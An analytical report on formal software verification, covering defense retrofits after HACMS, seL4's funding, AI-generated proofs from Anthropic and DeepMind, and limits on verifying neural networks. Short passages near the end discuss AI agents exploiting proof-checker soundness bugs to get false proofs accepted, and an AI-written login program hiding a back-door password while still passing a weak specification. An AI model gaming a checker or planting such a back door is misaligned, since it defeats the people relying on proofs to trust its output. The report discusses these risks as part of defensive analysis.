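The Collins team planned to start with a simple drone and finish with the avionics of the CH-47, a large army transport helicopter. It held its final demonstration at a company center in Huntsville, Alabama. In an article on the team's tools, Cofer (2022) writes that the team used them to build real avionics systems and concludes that the tools are practical for significant aerospace applications. This is the toolmakers' own judgment, and a demonstration at a company center provides little evidence about helicopters in service.

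PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) followed in 2024. According to Collins Aerospace (2024), the program aims to enable "traditional software developers" to produce and maintain high-assurance systems incrementally. Collins leads the INSPECTA team, which includes Kansas State, the engineering company DornerWorks, the University of New South Wales and Proofcraft.

One of the team's first goals was to extend seL4's proofs to more hardware. The kernel ran on 29 platforms, but the proofs held for only five, which kept many users from benefiting from them. The proofs depended on details such as the memory addresses of a board's devices, so even a simple change of board required a verification expert. Proofcraft is rewriting the proofs to treat such details as parameters, so that they apply to any board whose details meet certain conditions. In abstracts that seL4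 (2025) published for its annual summit, Gerwin Klein reports that the share of Arm platforms with a verified kernel rose from 13% to 90% in a year. The proofs also carried over to one new platform without any work by proof engineers.

The team has also narrowed the gap that HACMS left between AGREE's contracts and the code. The build tool HAMR now translates a model's contracts into conditions that each component's code must meet. Components can be written in the programming language Rust, and Verus, an automatic verification tool, checks their code against those conditions. HAMR can also generate tests from the same contracts. DornerWorks used this method for a firewall between a network driver and a virtual machine on seL4.

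The most visible result so far concerns RapidEdge, Collins's software for drones that carry out missions as a group. Cofer reported in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (September 2025) that RapidEdge had completed a surveillance mission while running unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. The test used a real computer board and simulated aircraft. The drones behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration without seL4. But two of RapidEdge's applications ran on the simulator instead, because RapidEdge needs several processor cores and seL4's support for them was unfinished.

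This was roughly the first step of the Little Bird retrofit, and an attacker who broke into RapidEdge would still control everything in that virtual machine. Cofer notes that the arrangement exposes only one interface to the outside, which leaves fewer ways in. The team's next steps include adding a firewall and a behavior monitor, deciding whether to split the software among several virtual machines, and moving to new flight hardware. Eight years after HACMS ended, one of its leading contractors was again near the beginning of a retrofit, this time on a different aircraft. Better tools shorten the work, but each system still needs its own retrofit.

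### Is any of it in a fielded weapon?

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, a 2025 account of its work on resilient software, claims that the agency has tools that can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities in nearly all existing and future military systems. It adds that many of these tools have passed to the armed services "for further maturation and operational use", and that DARPA has applied HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. It does not name a fielded weapon that runs the software.

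This account warrants caution because it repeats the claim that nobody has yet hacked the Little Bird system but leaves out the critical communications flaws that Draper Laboratory found in the final HACMS vehicles. It is more open about the difficulties of adoption, acknowledging that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones and take a long time to learn.

Shull counts more than 20 successful transitions to acquisition programs, again without naming them. The figure seems to cover all of DARPA's research on formal methods, including SafeDocs, a program on software that checks incoming files for malformed or malicious content. Some of the transitions may therefore have nothing to do with HACMS. An acquisition program can also be years away from putting anything into service.

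Formal methods have come closest to use in a fielded weapon with the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed drone. In June 2025 DARPA announced that the Air Force "will incorporate" them into the Reaper program. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025) describes the retrofit as already under way. The retrofit is one of a set of pilot projects that DARPA and the services fund jointly. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* gives each project about 24 months and calls for measurements of the resilience gained and the cost, time and expertise required. The Reaper's results are therefore unlikely before 2027.

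Other military projects are at earlier stages. Most of those below appear in the abstracts that seL4 (2026) published for its September summit.

| System | Work | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Air Force retrofit with DARPA | Under way in 2025, no published result |
| Collins drone mission computer | PROVERS | Simulation with real computer hardware, 2025 |
| Satellites | Flight software on seL4 from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force | In development, with tools for moving old software across |
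| Throwbot 3, a small robot that soldiers and police throw into buildings | Modified system on seL4 by DornerWorks | Demonstration planned for the 2026 summit |
| Army robotic vehicles | Secure version of a common robot software stack | In development |

The 2017 transition studies also covered ground robots and satellites. Their presence here shows that interest has lasted, but also that studies become products slowly. Announcements are a poor guide to how quickly this happens. For example, Shephard Media's *Rockwell Collins selected for cybersecurity work* reports a DARPA contract to apply HACMS technology to Navy programs, but no account of a resulting ship or weapon seems to have followed.

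No public source identifies a fielded weapon that runs HACMS software. One could exist in secret, since contractors do not usually publicize which kernel a missile uses. But DARPA has spent years trying to persuade the services to adopt these methods, so it would have strong reason to name a success if it could.

The pilot projects may at least produce better evidence than HACMS did. According to Supply Chain Connect's *DARPA Rolls Out New Software Systems Accelerator Program*, Fisher offered to pay for red-team tests of a company's system before and after a retrofit, with the work written up in a standard format. HACMS used the same before-and-after design, which lacked a control group. Shull's draft goes further and calls for comparing formal methods with other approaches to security. It also mentions a 2025 Pentagon assessment that found cost, quality and schedule benefits in one real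 acquisition, but the draft gives no figures.

### A new home for seL4

The largest change on the civilian side was in who looked after the seL4 kernel. Anyone could use seL4 after it became open source in 2014, but its development still depended on one research group. The seL4 Foundation opened in April 2020 to give the kernel a neutral home and raise money for it. seL4's history lists the founding members as Data61, the University of New South Wales, and the companies Cog Systems, DornerWorks, Ghost Locomotion and HENSOLDT Cyber.

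A year later, in 2021, the group lost its main backer when CSIRO, the Australian national science agency that included Data61, withdrew from the work. The project's history describes only the aftermath, in which the original team became "a network of organisations". Trustworthy Systems continued its research at the University of New South Wales. The leaders of the proof work founded Proofcraft, which sells verification services, and other seL4 experts joined Kry10, which is building a commercial operating system on the kernel.

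Unlike the Air Force's Multics redesign, seL4 continued after losing its sponsor. Its open license probably helped, because the scattered members of the team could all keep working on the same code and proofs.

Two companies that took part in the 2025 seL4 summit have built the kernel into their products. MEP makes voice systems that air traffic and maritime controllers use to talk to pilots and ships' captains. It chose seL4 to separate functions of different importance and to guarantee round-the-clock availability. NIO, a Chinese maker of electric cars, also benefits from the US military program that helped to mature seL4. It uses seL4 as the kernel in two parts of its vehicle operating system, SkyOS.

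The proofs' value for these products is less certain. NIO's engineers say they may need to change the kernel so that a failed system service can restart without disrupting the programs that depend on it. The existing proofs would not cover such changes until someone extended them. Neither company's summary gives the number of units in use or the exact kernel configuration.

Other civilian projects were less advanced. Neutrality was developing a way to isolate cloud customers from each other on large servers, and reported on a year of design work. Kry10 has written a manual on how to build safety-critical systems that could pass certification, which is still some way from a certified product. One founding member of the Foundation, the self-driving car company Ghost Locomotion (later Ghost Autonomy), closed in 2024. Most self-driving start-ups have struggled, and nothing suggests that the choice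 of kernel caused the closure.

There is no sign yet of a contractor using skills it acquired on a weapon to build a pacemaker. DornerWorks comes closest to the kind of company the HACMS managers had in mind, because it has worked with seL4 since 2015 and has medical and automotive customers as well as military ones. But its best-documented seL4 projects are the satellite software, the Throwbot and PROVERS. MEP and NIO benefited from the kernel being freely available rather than from a contractor reusing its military skills.

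### Waiting for a mandate

At the 2026 seL4 summit, a panel with members from Collins, Thales and the British defense ministry's research laboratory discussed why adoption was slow. The organizers described a deadlock in which companies will not invest in maturing the technology until there is a market, the market will not grow until authorities require the technology, and authorities will not require it until it is mature. This is the reverse of the managers' virtuous cycle, and it closely resembles the vicious circle that MacKenzie and Pottinger found in the Orange Book years.

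The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a civilian law, may be the first rule to break the deadlock. It applies in full from December 2027 and sets security requirements for connected products sold in the EU. Standards bodies are writing 41 standards to go with it, and authorities will presume that a product complies if it follows the relevant one. The draft standard for operating systems originally did not mention formal verification, so a company with a verified kernel would have had to supplement its proofs with weaker evidence, such as results from a tool that looks for memory errors.

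June Andronick, who heads Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, and the drafters accepted all three. The standard would list the proofs as "mitigations", or ways to address a risk, so manufacturers could apparently get credit for a proof but would not all have to supply one. The standard is not final, and Proofcraft sells such proofs. Still, a presumption of legal compliance would give manufacturers a commercial reason to have a proof, which US military purchasing has not yet done.

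### Who pays for new proofs

The market is still small, and government security agencies pay for much of the work on seL4's proofs. The table combines Proofcraft's announcements with abstracts from the 2025 summit.

| Funder | Work it supports |
|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain | Confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm |
| DARPA, through PROVERS | Proofs that carry over to new boards, and moving the mixed-criticality proof to 64-bit Arm |
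| Cyberagentur, Germany | Proofs for several processor cores, and a framework for proofs about whole systems |
| seL4 Foundation | Upkeep of the tools that check machine code against C |

The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. It began looking at seL4 in 2016 and has since moved from studying the kernel's guarantees to building products and systems on it. For its talk at the 2026 summit, the NCSC promised details of several real deployments, though the abstract does not name them.

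The Cyberagentur, a German government agency that funds cybersecurity research, has the broadest aim of the four, which is to verify the entire stack from the processor up to the operating system. Its program funds five projects over about four years, with partners in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Besides the work in the table, they cover defenses against side channels such as timing, the verification of device drivers, and an operating system written in Rust together with the processor it runs on. Christoph Hof of the Cyberagentur has speculated that proofs might one day replace certification.

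The original proof depended largely on one Australian public institute. Three foreign governments now share the cost of extending it, so the project is less vulnerable if one of them stops funding it. None of these announcements names a carmaker or medical company as the sponsor of a particular proof. Companies such as NIO contribute through their Foundation membership, but national security agencies still pay much of the cost.

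### Defense among other users

seL4 is only one verified system, and defense might look more or less important across the whole field. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, collected 32 examples, most recently revising the survey in January 2026. Regrouped by use, their list looks like this:

| Use | Systems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
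| Military ships and aircraft | 3 | SHOLIS, C-130J, Eurofighter Typhoon |
| Air traffic control | 1 | iFACTS in Britain |
| Rail and road | 2 | Roissy airport shuttle, Dutch tunnel controls |
| Nuclear power | 1 | Sizewell B in Britain |
| Cryptography and security libraries | 4 | Amazon's s2n, a version of the Signal messaging protocol |
| Operating systems and kernels | 8 | seL4, PikeOS, Microsoft's Hyper-V |
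| Compilers | 6 | CompCert, CakeML |
| Other | 7 | A secure web browser, a conference management system |

So verified software has long been in military service, but not because of HACMS, since all three military projects are older than the program. SHOLIS, which helps a ship's crew judge whether a helicopter can operate safely, came out of a 1991 British defense standard that called for formal methods in safety-critical software. It is a small example of the first link in the virtuous cycle working, because the buyer asked for proofs and a contractor supplied them. SHOLIS and the C-130J transport aircraft both used SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada that suits proof.

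The civilian projects are at least as substantial. The verified software in Britain's air traffic system has about 250,000 lines, and the work took more than 50 person-years. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the figures are 150,000 lines and 250 person-years. The work on Amazon's s2n covered only 700 lines and took more than three person-years. The projects proved different things, so these figures can't be used to rank the fields by efficiency, but they show that civilian operators were willing to pay for verification when a failure would have severe consequences.

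The survey defines deployment broadly. A system qualifies if there is strong evidence that several users run it in production, or if it is available on the web and the researchers could use it. The list therefore includes the Quark web browser and an early version of the CertiKOS hypervisor, which Fisher and colleagues classed as research prototypes in 2017. The researchers found candidates through publications and a questionnaire between December 2020 and October 2021, so secret systems and more recent ones are likely to be missing. For these reasons, the figure of three out of 32 can't be used to estimate the military's share.

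Counting the systems by sponsor would give a different result, but the survey's overview sorts them by field and does not record who funded them. Three had military uses, and four served civilian transport, air traffic or power. Most of the other 25 are general building blocks such as compilers, libraries and kernels. Military research money may have funded some of these, as it did part of the later work on seL4.

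In cloud computing, at least, expertise has been moving from commercial companies to the defense sector, the opposite of what the HACMS managers expected. DARPA held a colloquium in 2025 to win over the defense industry, and the agency's deputy director, Rob McHenry, declared it "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era". According to Military Embedded Systems, Amazon Web Services was among the speakers who described how they already used formal methods. Shull's draft strategy also seeks people who have made formal methods work in commercial companies, so that they can teach the government how to do it.

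## How has AI changed the cost of proving software correct?

When HACMS ended, proving software correct was slow work for a small number of specialists. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel. The usual figure of about 20 person-years leaves these out and counts only the proof, which took 11, and the tools, which took nine. The HACMS managers' own comparison of verified systems gives 13, because it counts building and proving but not the tools. Some of its other entries were much cheaper:

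| System | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years |
| CompCert | 42,000 lines of code and proof together | 3 person-years |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof together | Under 5 person-years |
| CertiKOS, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year |

By these figures, seL4 needed 48 lines of proof per line of code, and CertiKOS needed about nine. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives a ratio of 23 to 1 for seL4, based on 200,000 lines of proof and 8,700 lines of code. The 23-to-1 ratio probably describes the original 2009 proof, before the team added the security theorems.

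Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons why seL4 took so much more work than CompCert. First, a compiler's correctness is simple to specify, since the machine code must do only what the source program allows, whereas a kernel's correct behavior takes a long specification. Second, a compiler works in separate passes, more than ten in CompCert, and each can have its own proof, while the parts of a kernel depend on each other.

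The managers worried about delay as well as the shortage of experts and the effort required. Many verified systems lacked features because their builders had run out of time to prove them, and in fast-moving markets a late product may be worthless. The managers also advised against verifying existing code, because someone has to work out what it is supposed to do, and its programmers will not have made the choices that keep a proof simple.

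seL4's developers were more optimistic. They claimed in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that engineers could build high-assurance systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. But that claim applies to systems whose security comes mostly from isolation, so that engineers can reuse the kernel's proof and prove little else.

### Early signs

AI began to change these costs in 2025. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a researcher's surprise at how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked with proof assistants. The agent could complete many complex steps alone, though it still needed a human "project manager". Galois had the experience to judge this, having written the HACMS flight code.

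In *lf-lean*, the formal verification company Theorem had AI models translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq into Lean and prove each translation faithful. The models did 97% unaided. People solved six very hard statements in about two days of work, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimated that the whole task would have taken people at least three months, so the models reduced the labor roughly thirtyfold, excluding the work of building the tool. However, textbook material is far easier to verify than a kernel.

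In December 2025 the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that verification would become cheap enough for ordinary software (Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*). Two results from autumn 2026 substantially supported his prediction.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

The first came on October 22, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem started from fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already runs such tests on many open-source libraries.

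A fuzz test for a library that reads XML files, for example, might pass its input to the library and then exit. A fuzzer runs this program on as many inputs as it has time for. Anthropic and Theorem turned the same program into a theorem:

- for *every* input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could establish this. Claude wrote the proofs. Rocq's kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that checks each step, verified that they prove the theorems.

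*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz-test programs from 123 libraries and took a few weeks. The article doesn't give a price for the computing, so we can compare the work with seL4 only on time, not money. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) gives a figure of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

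The proofs assume that each program runs on a RISC-V processor as a single thread, with all its code in one file and a fixed amount of memory, and that Linux behaves as the model describes.

The project went against the HACMS managers' advice by verifying libraries that already existed. This was possible partly because the fuzz tests supplied the specification, so nobody had to work out what each library was for. Where a library had a bug, the theorem was false, and Claude had to repair the code before it could prove the theorem. In those cases the proof holds only for the repaired code. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. Anthropic is publishing specifications for programs it could not prove correct, so the 239 are the successes from a larger set of attempts.

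### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind's result followed on November 10. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. These properties cover much more than the absence of crashes, since they concern what an attacker can learn or forge.

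Two of them are easiest to see in a toy version of the protocol. Suppose two phones share a key *k*₀ and make a new key for each message with the rule *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ), where *H* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each phone deletes a key after using it. A thief who steals *k*₅ can compute *k*₆ but not *k*₄, so earlier messages stay secret, which is called forward secrecy. The thief can still read everything from then on, unless the phones mix a fresh secret *r* into the next key, *k*ᵢ₊₁ = *H*(*k*ᵢ, *r*). A thief who does not know *r* is then locked out, which is called post-compromise security.

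Signal's real protocol is far more elaborate, but it can fail in the same ways. A programmer can make a sound design insecure by forgetting to delete old keys or using the same *r* twice, so the proofs apply to the compiled code. They cover the handshake that sets up a conversation and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps changing the keys afterwards. Besides the two properties above, they establish that the handshake's key stays secret and that the parties are who they appear to be.

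An AI agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. A mathematical model described what each instruction of a 64-bit Arm processor does. A team of agents then searched for proofs without human help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the specification people had approved.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the material. Still, 26,000 lines is more than twice the length of the whole seL4 kernel.

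DeepMind also tested whether its specifications were strong enough to catch real mistakes. According to Schock, the team put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Both times the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure. A proof that the copy was secure would have shown that the specification was too weak.

The result covers only part of what a Signal user relies on. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the verified program is small, is built around the library for one-to-one conversations, and excludes the rest of libsignal and the phone app.

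The choice of target is striking because the red team found critical flaws in the communications security of the final HACMS vehicles. Nobody has shown that AlphaProof Code would work on an aircraft's radio link, but engineers now seem able to prove that real code communicates securely.

### How the new proofs compare with seL4's

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, remarks that people mean many different things by "formally verified". These three cases are a good illustration:

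| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A kernel | 239 test programs | One program built around Signal's library |
| Main property | All behavior fits a full specification | No crash on any input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication |
| Lines of proof | 480,000 | 180 million | 6.5 million |
| Time | 11 person-years, plus 9 on tools | A few weeks | Four weeks |
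| Proof assistant | Isabelle/HOL | Rocq | Lean |

The number of lines in a proof is a poor guide to its difficulty. Counts vary even for a single project. DeepMind's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the technical report gives 6.5 million. Keles puts Anthropic's total at a billion. Since no person writes or reads these lines, a long proof mainly takes computing time.

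The no-crash property is the weakest of the three. An XML library that ignored its input and always returned an empty document would satisfy it. The property is close to the memory safety that the Ivory language gave the HACMS flight code, but Galois had to rewrite that code in Ivory, while Anthropic could work with existing libraries. One of Anthropic's side results is closer to seL4. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published specification for that compression format.

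seL4's theorems also protect against other software on the same machine, however hostile it is. Anthropic's proofs take the good behavior of Linux for granted, and Linux is an unverified kernel far larger than seL4. HACMS put unverified programs on a verified kernel, and Anthropic has verified programs that run on an unverified one. A system that needs high assurance would want both.

Neither project repeated the seL4 proof, and both built on decades of earlier tools, so they don't show that a 20-year job now takes four weeks. But scarce experts and long delays are clearly smaller obstacles than they were to proving some valuable properties. The speed of the finished software, another worry in 2017, is hardly an issue when the proof is about unmodified code.

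In a cyber-retrofit, cheaper proofs may also soon let engineers prove some old components free of crashes, instead of only isolating them as Boeing did with the Little Bird's camera software. A proof about machine code applies to one compiled file, so engineers will have to rerun the proof, and perhaps repair it, when a new compiler version produces a different file.

### What is still hard

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, but the HACMS tests support their argument. One ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had assumed it could brake harder than it could. An AI could have quickly proved the controller correct under that assumption, but the vehicle would still have hit the obstacles.

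Fuzz tests gave Anthropic a ready-made specification, but only for crashes and whatever else the tests checked. No existing test suite describes when a drone should refuse an order. AI can draft a specification, as DeepMind's agent did for Signal, but a person still has to judge whether it expresses what people want.

Describing the machine is difficult too. Most people run the 123 libraries on x86 or Arm processors, as Anthropic acknowledges, and with a different standard C library from the one in the proofs. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to close this gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, compares two versions of the routine that tests whether two pieces of text are equal. The simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions and four jumps, while the version that the usual Linux library picks for the team's x86 processor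 has 316 instructions and 45 jumps.

Zellic and V12 began in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had a proof covering a complete run of a small x86 program. The proof holds only if the processor matches the one on the team's development machine, every memory request to Linux succeeds, and nothing outside interferes with the program. The theorem still holds if the program crashes during start-up, before its own code begins.

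AI-written proofs still depend on a sound checker. Kleppmann argued that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the proof assistant will reject it, and that getting a false proof past the checker was "virtually impossible". In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on soundness bugs in its kernel. Such bugs can make a checker accept a false proof. If a checker accepts a proof of a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, someone can use it to prove anything, including that any given program is secure.

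Human mathematicians are unlikely to stumble on such a bug and end up with a convincing false theorem. AI agents are more likely to, since they may try millions of variations and keep whatever the checker accepts. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel.

In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so a proof no longer has to rely on a single checker, and one command rechecks it with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, has its own proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. That proof is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked it, and it assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Con-leche could also go wrong if Lean's compiler has a bug, so Breitner used AI to translate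 it into Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug. A verification tool showed that the translation follows the same algorithm.

These defenses are good, but their scale is limited. Con-leche can check the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds, but De Moura says the present approach to outside checkers will not work for the billion-line projects some people now propose. The August bugs do not affect Anthropic's proofs, which are in Rocq, though Rocq's kernel could have its own bugs.

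### Who paid for the advance

Commercial laboratories produced both results, and there is no evidence so far that either project had a defense sponsor. DeepMind's technical report lists only authors from Google, and Anthropic's partner was a company. The proof assistants also originated outside the military, Rocq in French public research and Lean at Microsoft.

Tej Chajed, one of DeepMind's authors, and Nickolai Zeldovich, one of Anthropic's, both helped build FSCQ, the verified file system in the HACMS managers' comparison. This is evidence of a shared research community, but not of defense funding, since the comparison also includes seL4 and CompCert, which DARPA did not pay for. Work that DARPA did fund may still have helped indirectly, by training people and showing that proofs could work on real machines.

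As far as anyone can tell, military demand therefore contributed little to the largest fall in the cost of verification since HACMS. The military still stands to gain, because two of the obstacles in the Pentagon's draft strategy, the shortage of experts and the belief that proofs cost too much, should now be easier to overcome.

### Proofs about code and proofs about its author

An AI's ability to prove its own code correct does not make the AI itself provably safe. Claude's proof about an XML library establishes a result about that library, not about Claude. Similarly, if a stranger tells you that 8,051 is 83 times 97, you can confirm it by multiplying, but you learn very little about whether the stranger will be honest tomorrow. A proof checker lets people accept a proof from an unreliable author, which is why the method suits language models so well.

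How well a proof protects against a hostile author depends on its specification. A login program could be proved never to crash and still accept a secret password known only to the AI that wrote it. To exclude that back door, the specification would have to state who may log in. With a strong enough specification, people could safely use code from an AI they did not trust. But the proof would not cover how the AI behaves when it answers a question, gives advice or runs commands on a computer. Proving a theorem about that would require a specification of how the AI itself should behave, and nobody has written a complete one.

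## Why do these proofs transfer poorly to neural networks?

A neural network is also a short program. It multiplies its inputs by the network's parameters, adds the results, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this for each layer. Engineers could prove that code correct, as the seL4 team did for its kernel, but the proof would only show that the computer does the arithmetic properly. Whether the network recognizes a pedestrian depends on the parameters, which are learned in training rather than chosen by a person.

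The HACMS teams could write their main requirements in logic and built much of the software to be easy to analyze. Neither is true of most learned systems, so the size of a modern network is much harder to cope with than the size of an ordinary program.

### Writing the specification

On the HACMS aircraft, the most important requirement was that the flight computer should act only on authenticated commands. For every command *c*:

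- if the flight computer executes *c*, then *c* has passed the authentication check.

Both halves describe events inside the machine, so engineers can define them exactly. The matching requirement for a pedestrian detector *f* would have to hold for every image *x*:

- if *x* shows a pedestrian, then *f*(*x*) = "pedestrian".

The second half is easy to check, but the first half requires defining, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, people in costume and people half hidden behind a van. Nobody has written such a definition, and one precise enough to compute with would itself be a pedestrian detector, making it unnecessary to train a network.

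Researchers sometimes fill this gap with another network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the latest round of an annual contest for verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one set of problems, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, then draws a picture of a car at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool must determine whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges. The winning tool settled 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in 8 and finding counterexamples in 12. The 8 proofs apply only to pictures that the generator draws and don't establish that real cameras produce similar ones.

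"Do not deceive" is even harder to specify. Suppose the rule is that a language model must never assert a sentence that it internally treats as false. Someone would first have to identify which patterns of activity inside the network amount to treating a sentence as false. Even then, the rule would forbid fiction and allow misleading answers made of true sentences, such as a seller saying that a car passed its last inspection when that inspection took place before a crash. The sorting routine needed a second requirement to exclude a program that returned an empty list, but nobody knows how many requirements deception would need. Even a good mathematical definition might be useless to a verifier, for instance if it referred to what the listener would have believed with more information.

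Some learned systems do have usable specifications. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to the competition that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from sensor readings. One requirement is monotonicity, which means, for example, that the estimate must not rise as a sensor shows more wear. Seven tools settled all 62 of the Collins problems. Unlike a single pixel in a photograph, each input is a measurement with a physical meaning, so an engineer can state how a change in it should affect the estimate.

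### Software that nobody designed to be provable

The seL4 team developed the kernel and its proof together, for instance by replacing the scheduler so that confidentiality would be provable. The HACMS managers advised against verifying existing code, and a trained network is an extreme case of such code. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce errors on examples and does nothing to make the result easy to reason about.

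A neural network's layers are not modules in the HACMS sense. AGREE could rely on a component's contract without looking inside the component, but nobody can state what the fifth layer of an image classifier guarantees to the sixth. The network's units are not isolated from each other either. In a fully connected network, each unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so any unit may influence the final answer.

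Contracts made AGREE fast, but network verifiers usually have to work without them. AGREE uses assume-guarantee reasoning, and NeuralSAT's developers, who have a tool in the competition, have published work on this kind of reasoning for networks. But if a network was trained without contracts, someone has to find them afterwards.

Proofs about neural networks are also harder to keep up to date. When a programmer changes a few lines of seL4, proof engineers repair the parts of the proof that depend on them. Retraining a network can change nearly every parameter at once, and then the verifier has to start again.

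Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, which is the closest equivalent to designing code along with its proof. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers trained this way, four of which sort small photographs into ten classes. Of those four, the table shows the two of standard width, one for each size of change the networks were trained to withstand. Color values run from 0 to 255, so a change of 2/255 is two steps on that scale.

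| Largest change to any color value | Correct on unchanged photographs | Correct, with proof that no such change alters the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

These results were state of the art, but the network built to withstand larger changes misclassifies more than two in five ordinary photographs. Galois also accepted restrictions when it wrote flight code in Ivory, but they did not noticeably affect how the Little Bird flew.

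### Why the number of cases explodes

The trouble with size is easiest to see in a very small example. Take one input *x* between −1 and 1, and let

*y* = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

The function max(0, ·), known as a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *y* is the absolute value of *x*, which is never more than 1 here. Suppose a verifier has to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5.

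The cheapest method is to track the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. The first term lies between 0 and 1, and so does the second, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The method has lost track of the fact that the two terms cannot both be large for the same *x*. Splitting the problem into two cases recovers it:

- if *x* ≥ 0, the second term is 0 and the first is at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1;
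- if *x* < 0, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 1, so *y* ≤ 1.

With *n* such units, each with its own input, there are 2*ⁿ* combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. The verifier may have to consider these combinations because later layers mix the units' outputs. If the property concerned each unit separately, 2*n* cases would be enough.

Better bounds can delay the splitting. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (1 + *x*)/2 is never below max(0, *x*), and (1 − *x*)/2 is never below max(0, −*x*). When the verifier adds the two lines, *x* cancels out, which gives *y* ≤ 1 without splitting into cases. The best tools work this way. But at *x* = 0 the lines add up to 1, although *y* is 0. This gap can grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless, and then the tool has to split. Each split narrows the ranges and brings the lines closer to the true values.

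Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a proposed solution, here an input that violates the property, can be checked quickly by running the network on it. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one, so a verifier that was always fast would provide a fast method for all of them.

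The competition includes networks that are such translations, each encoding a logical formula. The inputs stand for variables that are true (1) or false (0). The first output reaches 1 only if those values make the formula true, and the second detects any input between 0 and 1. Proving that no combination of 0s and 1s brings the first output to 1 is the same as proving that the formula can never be true.

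NP-completeness explains less than it may seem to. Finding values that make a logical formula true is also NP-complete, and faster solvers for that problem helped make HACMS feasible. Verifying ordinary programs is even harder in theory, since no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop. Engineers can still prove programs correct because a programmer usually has reasons for expecting the code to work, and a proof can follow those reasons. A network may also work for good reasons, but nobody wrote them down, so a verifier often has little choice but to search.

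### From ACAS Xu to the latest competition

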